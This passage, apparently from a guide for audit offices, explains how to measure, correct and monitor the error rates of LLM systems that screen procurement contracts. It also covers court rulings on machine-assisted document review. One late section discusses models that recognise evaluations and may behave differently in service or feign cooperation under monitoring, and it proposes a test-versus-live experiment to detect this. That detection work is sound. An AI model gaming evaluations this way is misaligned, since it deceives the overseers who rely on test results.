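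Rarity causes even more trouble if an office uses a second LLM to label the reference set. Suppose the second LLM also has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the two make their mistakes independently. It labels 5,850 contracts as true cases, of which 4,950 are harmless. The first system flags 90% of the 900 real cases but only 5% of the harmless ones, so its recall appears to be 18%. If both LLMs tend to make the same mistakes, the apparent recall can be too high instead. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) reports errors of up to 37 percentage points in the estimated recall of a diagnostic model, even at a base rate of 10%.

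### Estimating what the system missed

The 100 missed cases are all among the contracts without an alert. Lawyers who use software to sort documents for litigation look for such misses with an elusion test. They read a random sample of the documents the software did not mark as relevant and count how many are relevant. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the elusion rate, which in the contract example is 100 out of 94,150, or 0.106%.

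If a random sample contains no true case, the rule of three gives the highest elusion rate that is still plausible. If the elusion rate is p, the chance that a random sample of n contracts contains no true case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If auditors read 3,000 contracts and find no true case, they can say with 95% confidence that the elusion rate is below about 0.1%, which means at most about 94 missed cases among the 94,150 contracts. With 900 confirmed cases among the alerts, recall would be at least 900/994, or about 91%.

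In the example, the auditors would find about three true cases in the sample on average, and none only 4% of the time. If they found three in 3,000, the estimate would be 94 missed contracts, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19 to 275. Even after reading 3,000 contracts, they could only narrow recall to between 77% and 98%.

Elusion rates also make a system look better than it is. A system that never raised an alert would have an elusion rate of 1% here, because 99% of the contracts are harmless. An office that samples 300 unflagged contracts, finds no wrongdoing and announces an elusion rate below 1% has shown little, since the system could have missed up to 941 cases and recall could be as low as 49%. The office should convert the elusion rate into recall before reporting the result.

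The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise a true case when they read one. Epping, Caplin and Duhaime (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss more positives when positives are rare. In their field experiment, labellers missed fewer positives when they received feedback on a balanced mix of cases and gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The problem is extreme in an elusion sample, where perhaps one case in a thousand is true. To measure how many true cases the auditors miss, the office can plant known cases in the sample without identifying them. If the auditors find only 80% of the planted cases, the upper limit of 0.1% should rise to 0.1%/0.8, or about 0.125%.

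The office can also sample more heavily where misses are likely, such as among contracts that almost triggered an alert. Dobi and colleagues use risk scores from other models to give high-risk items a greater chance of selection, then weight the results to correct for it. Every item keeps some chance of selection, even if it has no score, because otherwise a whole category of missed cases could go undetected.

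### Correcting a headline rate

An office may also want to report how common a violation is. In the example, the alert rate of 5.85% is almost six times the true rate. The alert rate a is the sum of true and false alerts, a = Rb + (1 − S)(1 − b). Solving for b gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

b = (a + S − 1)/(R + S − 1).

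With the figures above, (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) is 0.0085/0.85, or exactly 1%.

The correction is accurate only if the error rates it uses are accurate. If specificity is actually 94%, the system raises 5,940 false alerts and the alert rate is 6.84%. The office, still assuming 95%, would calculate 0.0184/0.85 and report about 2.2%, more than double the true rate. If specificity is 96%, the same calculation gives −0.2%, which is impossible. A one-point error in specificity therefore shifts the estimate by more than the true rate itself.

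*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to LLMs that grade other models' answers. It estimates the grader's recall and specificity from a small human-labelled sample and includes the uncertainty of both in the confidence interval. In simulations with a recall of 90%, a specificity of 70% and 200 human labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

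But auditors could also use the human labels without the LLM, by counting the true cases in a random sample. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that the LLM helps most when the true rate is near 50%. They tested seven LLMs, and none was accurate enough to beat direct counting on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, while one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

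Rare violations are at the unfavourable end of that range. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error in the contract example if auditors label 4,000 contracts by hand.

| Method | Margin around the true rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±0.80 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.68 points |
| Counting true cases in a random sample | ±0.31 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.29 points |
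| Counting separately in 1,000 alerts and 3,000 contracts without alerts | ±0.17 points |

Prediction-powered inference starts with the alert rate for all 100,000 contracts and adds the average difference between the auditors' labels and the system's in the hand-labelled sample. PPI++ refines this by giving the system's labels less weight when they are noisy, and here the weight would be only about 0.15. The method in the last row does best because the auditors supply all the labels and the system is used only to decide where they look. It combines a check of the alerts with an elusion test, so an office that does both already has the data it needs.

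These margins apply only to the example. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) notes that there is no general formula for predicting when prediction-powered inference or a similar method, design-based supervised learning, will beat labelling more documents by hand. The practical way to find out is to run a small pilot.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula still works when the base rate changes, provided recall and specificity stay the same. An office could measure the error rates once, on a set with plenty of true cases, and apply them to next year's contracts. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning need a new labelled sample each time, but according to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), their validity depends on how that sample was drawn, not on assumptions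 about the model's mistakes. For an official statistic about corruption risk, the extra labelling is probably justified. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) also warns against replacing the LLM's labels with human ones where they exist and leaving the rest uncorrected, because the bias can remain.

No correction can supply information missing from the file. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) notes that prediction-powered methods assume an expert can read a text and assign its true label. That assumption fails for the asphalt plant clause if the file does not say how many plants lie within 30 kilometres. One remedy the paper describes is to treat an expert panel's vote as the true label and add the experts' disagreement to the uncertainty. The corrected figure is then the share of contracts such a panel would call restrictive, which may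 differ from the share that broke the law.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Many systems can score each contract, and the office chooses how high the score must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alerts. Suppose the same system can run at two thresholds, and reviewing an alert takes four hours.

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
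| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| True alerts | 900 | 700 |
| False alerts | 4,950 | 990 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 300 |
| Precision | 15% | 41% |
| Hours of review | 23,400 | 6,760 |

Moving from the strict to the lenient setting adds 4,160 alerts, of which 200 are true. Fewer than 5% of the added alerts are therefore true, compared with 15% of all alerts at the lenient setting. Whether the added alerts are worth reviewing depends on three costs.

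Let M be the loss from a missed case, H the cost of a review, F the harm of a false accusation, and q the share of false alerts that end in one despite the review. If a contract has probability p of being a true case, and a review always confirms true cases, the review is worthwhile when pM > H + (1 − p)qF. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (H + qF)/(M + qF).

Suppose each missed case costs €50,000, each review takes four hours at €50 an hour, and each false accusation does €100,000 of harm. If one false alert in 200 becomes an accusation, qF is €500 and the threshold is 700/50,500, or 1.4%. The share of real cases among the added alerts is well above that, so the office should choose the lenient setting. If one in 20 becomes an accusation, qF is €5,000, the threshold rises to 9.5%, and the strict setting is better. So the quality of the human review affects how sensitive the system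 should be.

F is the hardest number to defend. An office pays for its own reviews, but the harm of a false accusation falls mostly on the supplier and is easy to leave out. Leaving it out would lower the threshold to 0.4% in both situations. An office that will not put a price on a damaged reputation could instead cap the number of false accusations. Staff time may also limit the choice, because an office with only 7,000 hours for reviews cannot use the lenient setting, whatever the result of the formula.

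The formula requires a real probability, and an LLM's statement that it is "90% confident" can't be treated as one until someone checks it. The office can also use the share of repeated runs in which the system raises the alert as a score. With either score, the office should group contracts with similar scores and use the reference set to check how many in each group are true cases. If only 3% of contracts scored around 10% are true cases, the score needs adjusting before anyone sets a threshold on it.

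### Different suppliers, different error rates

A system with an overall specificity of 95% can have very different specificities for different groups of suppliers. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 contracts went to new firms and 80,000 to established ones, with a base rate of 1% and a recall of 90% in both groups. If specificity is 87% for new firms and 97% for established ones, the system raises 2,574 false alerts about new firms and 2,376 about established ones, for the same total of 4,950. But a harmless contract with a new firm is more than four times as likely to trigger an alert as one with an established firm, and precision is under 7% for new firms and 23% for established ones.

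An office should compare recall and specificity across groups, because precision also changes with the base rate. If recall and specificity were the same for both groups but true cases were four times as common in one, precision would be 43% in that group and 15% in the other. Differences in specificity take fairly little labelling to detect, since most contracts are harmless. With 400 labelled harmless contracts per group, the margins of error would be about ±3 points for the new firms and ±2 for the established ones, small enough to distinguish a specificity of 87% from one of 97%. Comparing recall takes much more labelling, because only 200 of the new firms' 20,000 contracts are true cases.

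Using one correction for every group can create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose 1% of contracts are true cases among both domestic and foreign suppliers, but specificity is 95% for domestic suppliers and 94% for foreign ones. An office that assumes 95% for everyone would report rates of 1% and 2.2%, and might conclude that foreign suppliers are twice as likely to break the rules.

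Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real example of this problem when using LLMs to grade two other models' answers. He summarises a grader's quality as J = R + S − 1, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better. The same arithmetic applies to comparing suppliers, so his advice to check J separately for each model would mean labelling a separate sample for each supplier group.

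Error rates depend on the kind of market as much as on the kind of firm. The OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026) cites the European Court of Auditors' finding that the share of EU procedures with a single bid rose from about 23.5% in 2011 to over 40% in 2021. If 40% of tenders had one bidder and 1% were true cases, an alert based on single bidding alone could have a precision of at most 2.5%. The paper also cites Italian data in which common red flags, including the number of bidders, predicted little on their own but much more when combined with information on subcontracting and geographic concentration. A system that relies on single bidding would therefore raise more false alerts in markets with few suppliers, so offices should measure its errors by sector too.

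### How courts came to accept machine-sorted documents

Courts have dealt with missed documents for more than a decade. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery (disclosure in English courts). Reading millions of emails is often too expensive, so lawyers began to use predictive coding, also called technology-assisted review. A lawyer labels some documents as relevant or not, and the software uses those examples to sort or rank the rest.

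*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012) appears to be the first court opinion to approve predictive coding. Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, was hearing a case about alleged discrimination against women at MSL, a public relations firm. There were about three million emails to search, and both sides had accepted predictive coding in principle but disagreed about how to do it.

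Under the plan, senior lawyers would train the software by labelling a random sample of 2,399 emails, along with others found by keyword and by judgement. They would then check at least 500 documents in each of seven rounds. Finally, they would run an elusion test by reading another random sample of 2,399 from the documents the software had discarded. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every document it looked at in this process, except legally privileged ones.

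The sample size comes from the usual formula for a 95% confidence level and a margin of two points, 1.96² × 0.25/0.02² = 2,401, slightly reduced because the collection is finite. If the final sample contained no relevant emails, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.125% on the elusion rate. In a collection of three million, up to about 3,750 relevant emails could still have been missed.

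MSL wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at $5 each. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" and ruled that the cut-off had to depend on the statistics. The plaintiffs also complained that the plan did not say how many relevant documents the final sample could contain before the search counted as a failure. Peck declined to set a number in advance, because one crucial document might mean retraining the software, while several that added nothing might not matter. He therefore approved a method for gathering evidence about recall before there were any results, without setting a minimum recall.

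Peck was willing to do so partly because the alternatives performed badly. He cited a 1985 study in which experienced searchers tried to find at least 75% of the relevant documents in a collection of 40,000. They believed they had succeeded, but on average they had found 20%. A district judge upheld Peck's rulings two months later.

An Irish court also approved predictive coding in 2015, and the English High Court did so in 2016. The English judgment, *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd* (Matthews, 2016), covered 3.1 million files. It quoted figures from the Irish judgment, in which manual review had an average recall of 59.3% and a precision of 31.7%, compared with 76.7% and 84.7% for technology-assisted review. In *Pyrrho*, a lawyer would label 1,600 to 1,800 documents to train the software. Reviewers would then assess random samples of documents without seeing the software's decisions,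 and sampling would continue until they overturned few enough of those decisions.

Matthews listed ten reasons for his approval, several of them practical. Manual review would cost at least several million pounds, while estimates for the software ranged from about £182,000 to £469,000 plus monthly hosting fees. The claims were worth tens of millions, the parties had agreed to use the software, and there was time to try another method before the trial. He left other cases to be decided on their own facts. A few months later, the High Court approved predictive coding over one party's objection in *BCA Trading*, according to Mondaq's *Acceptance of predictive coding in the UK continues to grow*.

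### LLM-based review in 2025 and 2026

LLMs can sort documents from written instructions, without a lawyer first labelling thousands of examples. *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on 1 July 2026, was one of the first US rulings on this use (Baker McKenzie, *Early court approval for AI document review*, 2026). The federal court in northern California allowed LinkedIn to use Relativity aiR, an LLM-based review product. The court treated the product as a form of technology-assisted review and applied the ordinary tests of reasonableness and proportionality (Arnold & Porter, *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny*, 2026). In *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) find the court's restraint notable because it neither announced its approval of AI nor gave the tool extra scrutiny.

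The plaintiffs had asked for elusion estimates, document error rates and data on the reviewers, but the court refused to order LinkedIn to disclose them, according to Epiq's *AI and the Law*, a commentary from a company that sells discovery services. LinkedIn had disclosed its use of the tool and answered some further questions. To get the rest, the plaintiffs would have had to point to a specific gap in the documents they received, which is hard to do without knowing what the system missed. Peck, by contrast, had praised MSL's openness and recommended it for future cases.

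The court also let LinkedIn filter the documents by search terms before the LLM saw them. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs had not challenged the terms. Such filtering can hide a large loss of recall. If the search terms keep 80% of the relevant documents and the LLM finds 90% of those, the combined recall is 72%, but an elusion test that samples only the documents the LLM read would suggest 90%. An audit office that first filters contracts by value or keyword should include the excluded contracts in its elusion sample.

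Practitioners still treat measurement as important after *Schulte*. DLA Piper (2026) lists elusion, precision and recall among the important parts of a defensible review. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* points out that courts have required fuller disclosure in earlier cases, and that an order in the same district on 2 July 2026 made a party hand over a sample. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* cites a 2025 ruling involving Uber and advises parties to prepare for questions about validation, although the court in that case acknowledged that its approach was not traditional practice. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* notes that *Schulte* is a narrow ruling tied to its facts.

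### From finding documents to accusing people

These rulings reasonably support an audit office using an LLM to decide which contracts its staff read first, and leaving some unread if sampling shows that the unread ones include few true cases. The courts compared machine-assisted search with slow and error-prone human search, and did not demand perfection. An office that can read only a few thousand of its 100,000 contracts faces a similar choice.

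The support is weaker than it first appears, because in several of these cases the parties had agreed on the method, whereas a supplier under audit has not. In litigation, the other side also has a strong interest in finding what is missing. An audit office may have no such opponent, in which case the 100 missed contracts will go unnoticed unless the office looks for them itself.

A false positive can also do more harm in audit work than in *Da Silva Moore*, where it was an irrelevant email that cost $5 to review. A false alert about a supplier can lead to an investigation or a damaging leak. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* argued that predictive coding had to meet the standards for expert evidence in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision. Peck rejected this because the software only found the emails, and an email's admissibility would depend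 on the email itself. He added that the standards would apply if MSL had an expert present the results of the process at trial. By the same reasoning, an auditor who relies on an unlawful clause in a contract can defend the finding by showing the clause, however she found it. If she relies on the alert itself, she has to defend a system whose alerts, in the example, are wrong 85% of the time.

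## Monitoring the system once it is in use

Error rates measured before launch apply to the documents, model, prompt and law of that time, all of which change. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the model or the meaning of the labels that alters the error rates. Auditors are unlikely to notice drift from the alerts alone, because an LLM that has started to miss half the restrictive clauses writes as fluently as before about the ones it still finds.

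### What changes after launch

New kinds of document are the most obvious source of drift. Suppose an office tested its system on construction tenders, and then a ministry starts buying cloud services. The cloud specifications may restrict competition through required certificates and data formats instead of distance limits, and the system may miss these restrictions.

New rules can change the correct answer. If parliament raises the minimum tender period from 10 days to 15, the town's 12-day deadline becomes unlawful. An LLM may keep applying the old minimum from its training data, and some labels in the reference set will be wrong.

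Suppliers also adapt. Three firms that submit sham bids for one another may learn that shared phrases trigger alerts, and use an LLM to reword two of the bids. Recall then falls because the system misses rigged bids it would previously have flagged.

Other changes come from the system itself. A vendor may update the model without changing the product's name. Someone may edit the prompt to fix one kind of error and cause another, as the one-sided corrections to the Veterans Affairs tool may have done. If a clerk adds 5,000 old contracts to the document store, passages from them may push the town's own annex out of the ten passages that the software gives the model.

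Precision can also fall without the system getting any worse. If the base rate in the earlier example halved to 0.5%, precision would drop from 15% to 8%. An office that sees a larger share of false alerts should therefore check whether violations have become rarer before it blames the model.

### A monitoring plan

The plan begins before launch with a frozen test set, a copy of the locked reference set that nobody alters afterwards. The office runs the system on this set several times and records recall, specificity and the number of files whose result varies between runs as the baseline. It repeats the test whenever someone changes the model, prompt, settings or document store, and once a month in case the vendor has made an unannounced change.

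An office should compare versions file by file, because the same error totals can be weak or strong evidence that the new version is worse. Suppose the old version made 40 errors on 400 files and the new one made 48 on the same files. If the versions disagreed on 28 files, with the old one right on 18 and the new one right on 10, the difference may be luck. A fair coin tossed 28 times splits at least that unevenly about 18% of the time. If they disagreed on only 8 files and the old version was right on all 8, the equivalent probability is under 1%.

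A frozen set can't reveal changes in the outside world, so the office also needs samples of current cases.

| Change | Rerun of the frozen set | Samples of current cases |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of document | Does not reveal it | Reveal it |
| New rules | Reveals it only after relabelling | Reveal it if the labellers apply the new rule |
| Suppliers' new wording | Does not reveal it | Reveal it if they include contracts without alerts |
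| Vendor's model update | Reveals it | Reveal it slowly |
| Edited prompt | Reveals it | Reveal it slowly |
| Changed document store | Reveals it only if the test uses the live store | Reveal it slowly |

Each month, the office draws one random sample of alerts and another of contracts without alerts. Two auditors label both samples blind, as they did for the reference set. Auditors also label alerts in their normal work, but they know the system's output when they do.

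Precision measured on a small sample can vary a lot by chance. If the true precision is 15% and auditors label 200 alerts a month, the standard error of the measured precision is √(0.15 × 0.85/200), or 2.5 percentage points. The measured precision will therefore fall between about 10% and 20% (20 to 40 true alerts) in roughly 95% of months, even if the system has not changed. A fall from 18% in March to 12% in April is weak evidence of drift.

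Control limits define how far a measurement may stray from the baseline before the office investigates. If the measurement crosses the limits by chance in 5% of months, the office has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Setting the limits three standard errors from the baseline, at about 7.4% and 22.6%, reduces this to about 3%. But if precision fell to 10%, the monthly measurement would fall below the lower limit only about 9% of the time, and the office would take almost eleven months on average to detect the drop.

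A cumulative sum is quicker because it adds up small shortfalls. The office starts with a total of zero, adds 25 minus the number of true alerts in each month's sample, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. 25 is halfway between the 30 true alerts expected at a precision of 15% and the 20 expected at 10%. The office investigates when the total reaches 13. Months with 22, 19 and 21 true alerts add 3, 6 and 4, which triggers an investigation even though no single month crossed the lower limit. On average, this method would detect the fall to 10% in about three months, and false alarms would still be decades apart.

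Falling recall is harder to detect because elusion samples contain few true cases. If auditors read 250 contracts without alerts each month, they would expect to find about three missed cases over a year if recall is 90%, and about ten if it has fallen to 70%. In most months they would find one or none at either recall level.

The office can detect a fall in recall faster by planting known cases among the incoming files. With 50 planted cases a month and a recall of 90%, the system should flag about 45. If the office investigates whenever the system flags 38 or fewer of them, it would notice a fall to 70% in about 86% of months, with very few false alarms. But planted cases resemble wrongdoing the office already knows about, so they won't show whether the system misses the reworded sham bids. The office still needs the elusion sample to check for those.

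The plan also needs thresholds for suspending the system. One can be the minimum precision calculated from the costs of reviews and mistakes, which was 9.5% in the earlier example with one accusation per 20 false alerts. If precision stayed below that level, the average alert would do more harm than good. Some events justify suspension on their own, such as sending a supplier an official letter that contains an invented clause. Someone must have the authority to suspend the system, and the office needs a fallback, perhaps rule-based checks and a random selection of contracts.

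The office keeps an incident log for failures that are too rare for sampling to catch. Each entry identifies the output and the system version, describes the harm or near miss, and records who noticed it. It also records which other outputs may have the same fault and what the office changed. The file that caused the problem goes into a separate collection of test cases, so that results on the frozen set stay comparable over time. The number of logged incidents is not an error rate, because it depends on whether people notice and report them.

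### Why the same file can give different answers

Outputs can vary without any change to the system, because the software usually picks tokens partly by chance. It calculates the probability of each possible token from the model's scores z, using pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at temperature zero the software always picks that token. Even then, the same file often produces different answers on different runs, although it should produce the same one every time.

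Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrates this with a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

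The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it first adds the two 4s and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the chips divide up the sums. The number of other customers using the server can therefore change an auditor's answer, even though the contents of their requests never mix with hers. Thinking Machines Lab found that these differences do not come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a popular explanation. The server repeats its results exactly when it receives exactly the same set of requests.

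The researchers then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the approach was added to SGLang, a program for running LLMs on one's own servers. An audit office that hosts its own model could probably accept the delay, since it can process contracts overnight. An office that uses a vendor's service can get deterministic outputs this way only if the vendor offers the option.

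*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips, along with the batch size, can also significantly change the output, even when the software always picks the top token. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, because a small rounding difference early on can lead to different steps and sometimes a different answer.

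A change in wording doesn't matter to an auditor if the alert stays the same. Rounding matters most when two labels have nearly equal scores. If "restrictive" scores only slightly above "harmless" for the asphalt clause, a tiny change can reverse the label. The office can find such files by running each file in the frozen set five times and counting those with mixed results. If 12 of 400 files give mixed results, the office should treat a single run on a similar file with caution. Making the system deterministic would hide this uncertainty without resolving it, because the system would give the same arbitrary label every time.

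### Input order and unannounced model updates

The order of the passages in the input can also affect an LLM's answer. If the software rebuilds the index of the document store, a search may return the same passages in a different order, and an alert may disappear although nobody edited a document. Testers can check for this by reversing or shuffling the passages in each test file. They should do the same with competing bids, since a system that favours whichever bid comes first would give that supplier an advantage. They should also run each order several times, or they may mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of order.

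A similar comparison can reveal that a vendor has changed its model without notice. The office sends the same short questions to the service every week and compares how often each answer appears with earlier results, because one different answer proves little. Suppose the system labelled a clause restrictive in 120 of 200 runs last month and in 90 of 200 this month. The difference of 15 percentage points is about three times its standard error of 4.9 points, which is strong evidence of a change.

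Borderline clauses, which the system labels "restrictive" about half the time, are best for detecting the effect of an update. If an update shifts the log-odds of that label by a small amount δ, its frequency p changes by about p(1 − p)δ. The standard error of the difference in frequency between two sets of n runs is √(2p(1 − p)/n), so the ratio of the change to the standard error is δ√(np(1 − p)/2), which is largest when p is 50%. Detecting the same shift in a clause that the system flags 95% of the time would take about five times as many runs. At temperature zero, most of these frequencies would be close to 0% or 100%, so the office should use a higher temperature for this test even if its live system runs at zero.

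This test shows only that something has changed, so the office then reruns the frozen set to find out whether the new model is better or worse. The contract should also require notice of updates, because a change detected on Friday may already have affected a week of alerts.

### Records that outlast the model

A supplier may challenge a finding years after the system raised the alert. The office may then need to show what the system received and what it returned, and it needs the following records to do so.

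| Record | Question it helps answer later |
|---|---|
| Original file and the text extracted from it | Did a bad scan turn "12 days" into "72 days"? |
| Full prompt and settings, including temperature | Which instructions did the model receive? |
| Search query, retrieved passages and their order | Did the decisive clause reach the model? |
| Exact model version, serving software and hardware | Would a rerun use the same system? |
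| Every output, including discarded runs | Did someone rerun the file until an alert appeared? |
| Official's decision, with date and reasons | Who turned the alert into a finding, and why? |

Text takes up little space. If each request contains ten passages of 300 words, the English text for 100,000 contracts takes up roughly 2 gigabytes. Scans need more space, but the office usually has to keep those anyway. It can also store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code computed from the contents, and recompute it later to check that nobody has altered the file.

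Collecting the records in one place is harder because the search software, the model and the auditor's working papers may be on different machines, often controlled by different companies. Each log therefore needs the same case number and a reliable time stamp. Logs may also contain personal data that the office cannot legally share, which affects who may inspect them and how long the office may keep them.

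Vendors eventually retire old models. After that, an office can still reconstruct an alert from its logs, but it can no longer rerun the file or run new experiments on the old model. In the road repair example, nobody could repeat the test that replaced the winning firm's name, and a similar test on the successor would show only how the successor behaves.

The office should therefore negotiate advance notice of a model's retirement and use that time to run such tests on files still in dispute. It should also run the old and new models side by side on the frozen set and on current files, then set a new baseline, because the old error rates do not apply to the new model. An office that hosts an open model can keep a copy of its parameters if the licence allows it. It would also need the serving software, and even then the model may not reproduce every word on different hardware.

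### What official bodies ask for and what auditors found

There is still little official guidance on monitoring. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review based on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on people. The plan above mostly covers the first category.

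The participants said they lacked trusted standards, baselines, thresholds for acting on deviations, and good labelled data from real use. They also disagreed or were unsure about how often to monitor and who should do it. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The review does not measure how common these concerns are, and it sets no sample sizes or limits, so an office has to work out its own. US federal agencies also have continuous monitoring requirements, which Rao and colleagues trace to memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget.

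The *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) from EUROSAI, the European organisation of national audit institutions, found that many governments reported productivity gains but did not consistently monitor or evaluate their AI projects. Twelve national audit institutions, coordinated by Israel's, carried out the audit to assess how prepared their governments are for AI. The governments' performance indicators often focused on efficiency. Such indicators, like the time savings expected from Bulgaria's ODIS, could stay the same even if recall fell by a third.

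EUROSAI found that only half of the ten countries that answered had surveyed AI use across government sectors. Without such a survey, a government may not know which systems it needs to monitor. Most countries also rely on outside suppliers, at least in part, for language technology in their own languages. EUROSAI recommends making clear who is responsible for maintenance, monitoring, documentation and updates. Not every audit institution could answer all of the more than 92 questions, and the percentages are often based on eight or ten replies.

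The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the province's ministry for public service delivery had a process for approving AI projects but no roles, guidelines or timelines for tracking them after a steering committee had endorsed them. The ministry relied on the vendor's tests for a service that verifies identities by facial recognition. One test included 214 people, which the vendor's own report described as too few. The ministry had no plan to monitor the service for bias after launch. It has since told the auditors that it is introducing the service in phases with more diverse testers, but the auditors have not verified this.

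The auditors also examined how Ontario selected AI scribes, which turn recorded conversations between health professionals and patients into medical notes, a task similar to summarising a case file. The procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the notes. The notes from all 20 approved vendors contained errors. Nine systems invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patients' mental health in at least one recording. Accuracy made up only 4% of the total score and had no minimum, so a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still be approved.

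The vendors also produced the notes offline. They had to attest that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. If a system wrote a clean note in 40% of runs, five attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one clean note. This makes the errors in the submitted notes more worrying, because a system whose vendor picked its best run would do worse in ordinary use. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores and consider live demonstrations in future, but rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias controls more weight.

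Monitoring can also miss most use when staff turn to unapproved tools. Between April and August 2025, Ontario's approved assistant, Microsoft Copilot Chat, accounted for about 6% of government staff's use of popular generative AI websites. The rest was on unapproved sites. The ministry says Copilot's monthly users have since grown to about 23,000. An audit office could monitor its official system closely while its staff paste contracts into another one, for which the office has no log, baseline or incident reports.

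### Whether test results predict behaviour in service

A system can do well in a test and worse in service because the test files were clean, the vendor chose its best run or the document store has since changed. A more unusual possibility is that the model recognises the test. Rao and colleagues note that researchers have found models that can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that such models behave differently in real use. They also cite warnings that a model could deliberately appear cooperative while someone monitors it.

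This evidence concerns AI models in general, and a model can recognise a test without performing differently in it. A model that sorts tenders also has fewer clues that it is being tested than one in an elaborate simulated scenario, provided the test uses the live system's prompt and file format. Some test files could still stand out, for example if a company's invented name looks artificial or a file from a famous scandal looks like a benchmark question. For document reading, the ordinary causes deserve attention first, but an office can check for all the causes with the same experiment.

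Suppose testers take 200 tenders known to be restrictive and run each one twice, once through the test software and once planted among the day's real files. The system flags 180 in the test and 160 in live use. The results differ for 24 tenders, with 22 flagged only in the test and 2 only in live use. A split this uneven would almost never occur by chance, so something about the live setting is reducing recall.

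The testers then remove the differences one at a time. They run the test with the live document store, then with the live system's scanning step, and then with its exact instructions. If the gap closes at one of these steps, they have found an ordinary fault. If it remains, they can vary only the signs of a test, such as artificial names or a heading that mentions an evaluation. If recall changes with those signs alone, recognition of the test becomes a serious explanation. The model's stated reasoning may mention the test, but the lack of a mention is weak evidence that the model failed to recognise it.

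## What auditors need: a trail from finding to source

Error rates describe how a system performs over thousands of files, but an auditor who reports that one town restricted competition has to show that this particular statement is right. She does so with evidence and with working papers, the records of what the audit team did and why. Audit offices had rules for both long before LLMs existed. Their requirements depend on whether the auditor is using an LLM or examining somebody else's.

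### The auditor as user and as examiner

An auditor who uses an LLM to review a town's road repair tender must be able to show that the facts in her finding are true, that the law she cites applies, and that a colleague could reach the same conclusion from the same documents. She is auditing the tender, not the LLM, so a finding that meets these requirements is no weaker if the LLM pointed her to a clause about asphalt by luck.

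Suppose she instead audits a welfare ministry's use of an LLM to sort benefit applications into "approve" and "investigate". She must be able to show how often the system sends eligible people to an investigation, how the ministry tested it, and who can overrule it. She now also looks for correct outputs with a bad cause, such as the applicant's surname. The system's outputs are her main evidence, whereas in the tender audit they were only leads.

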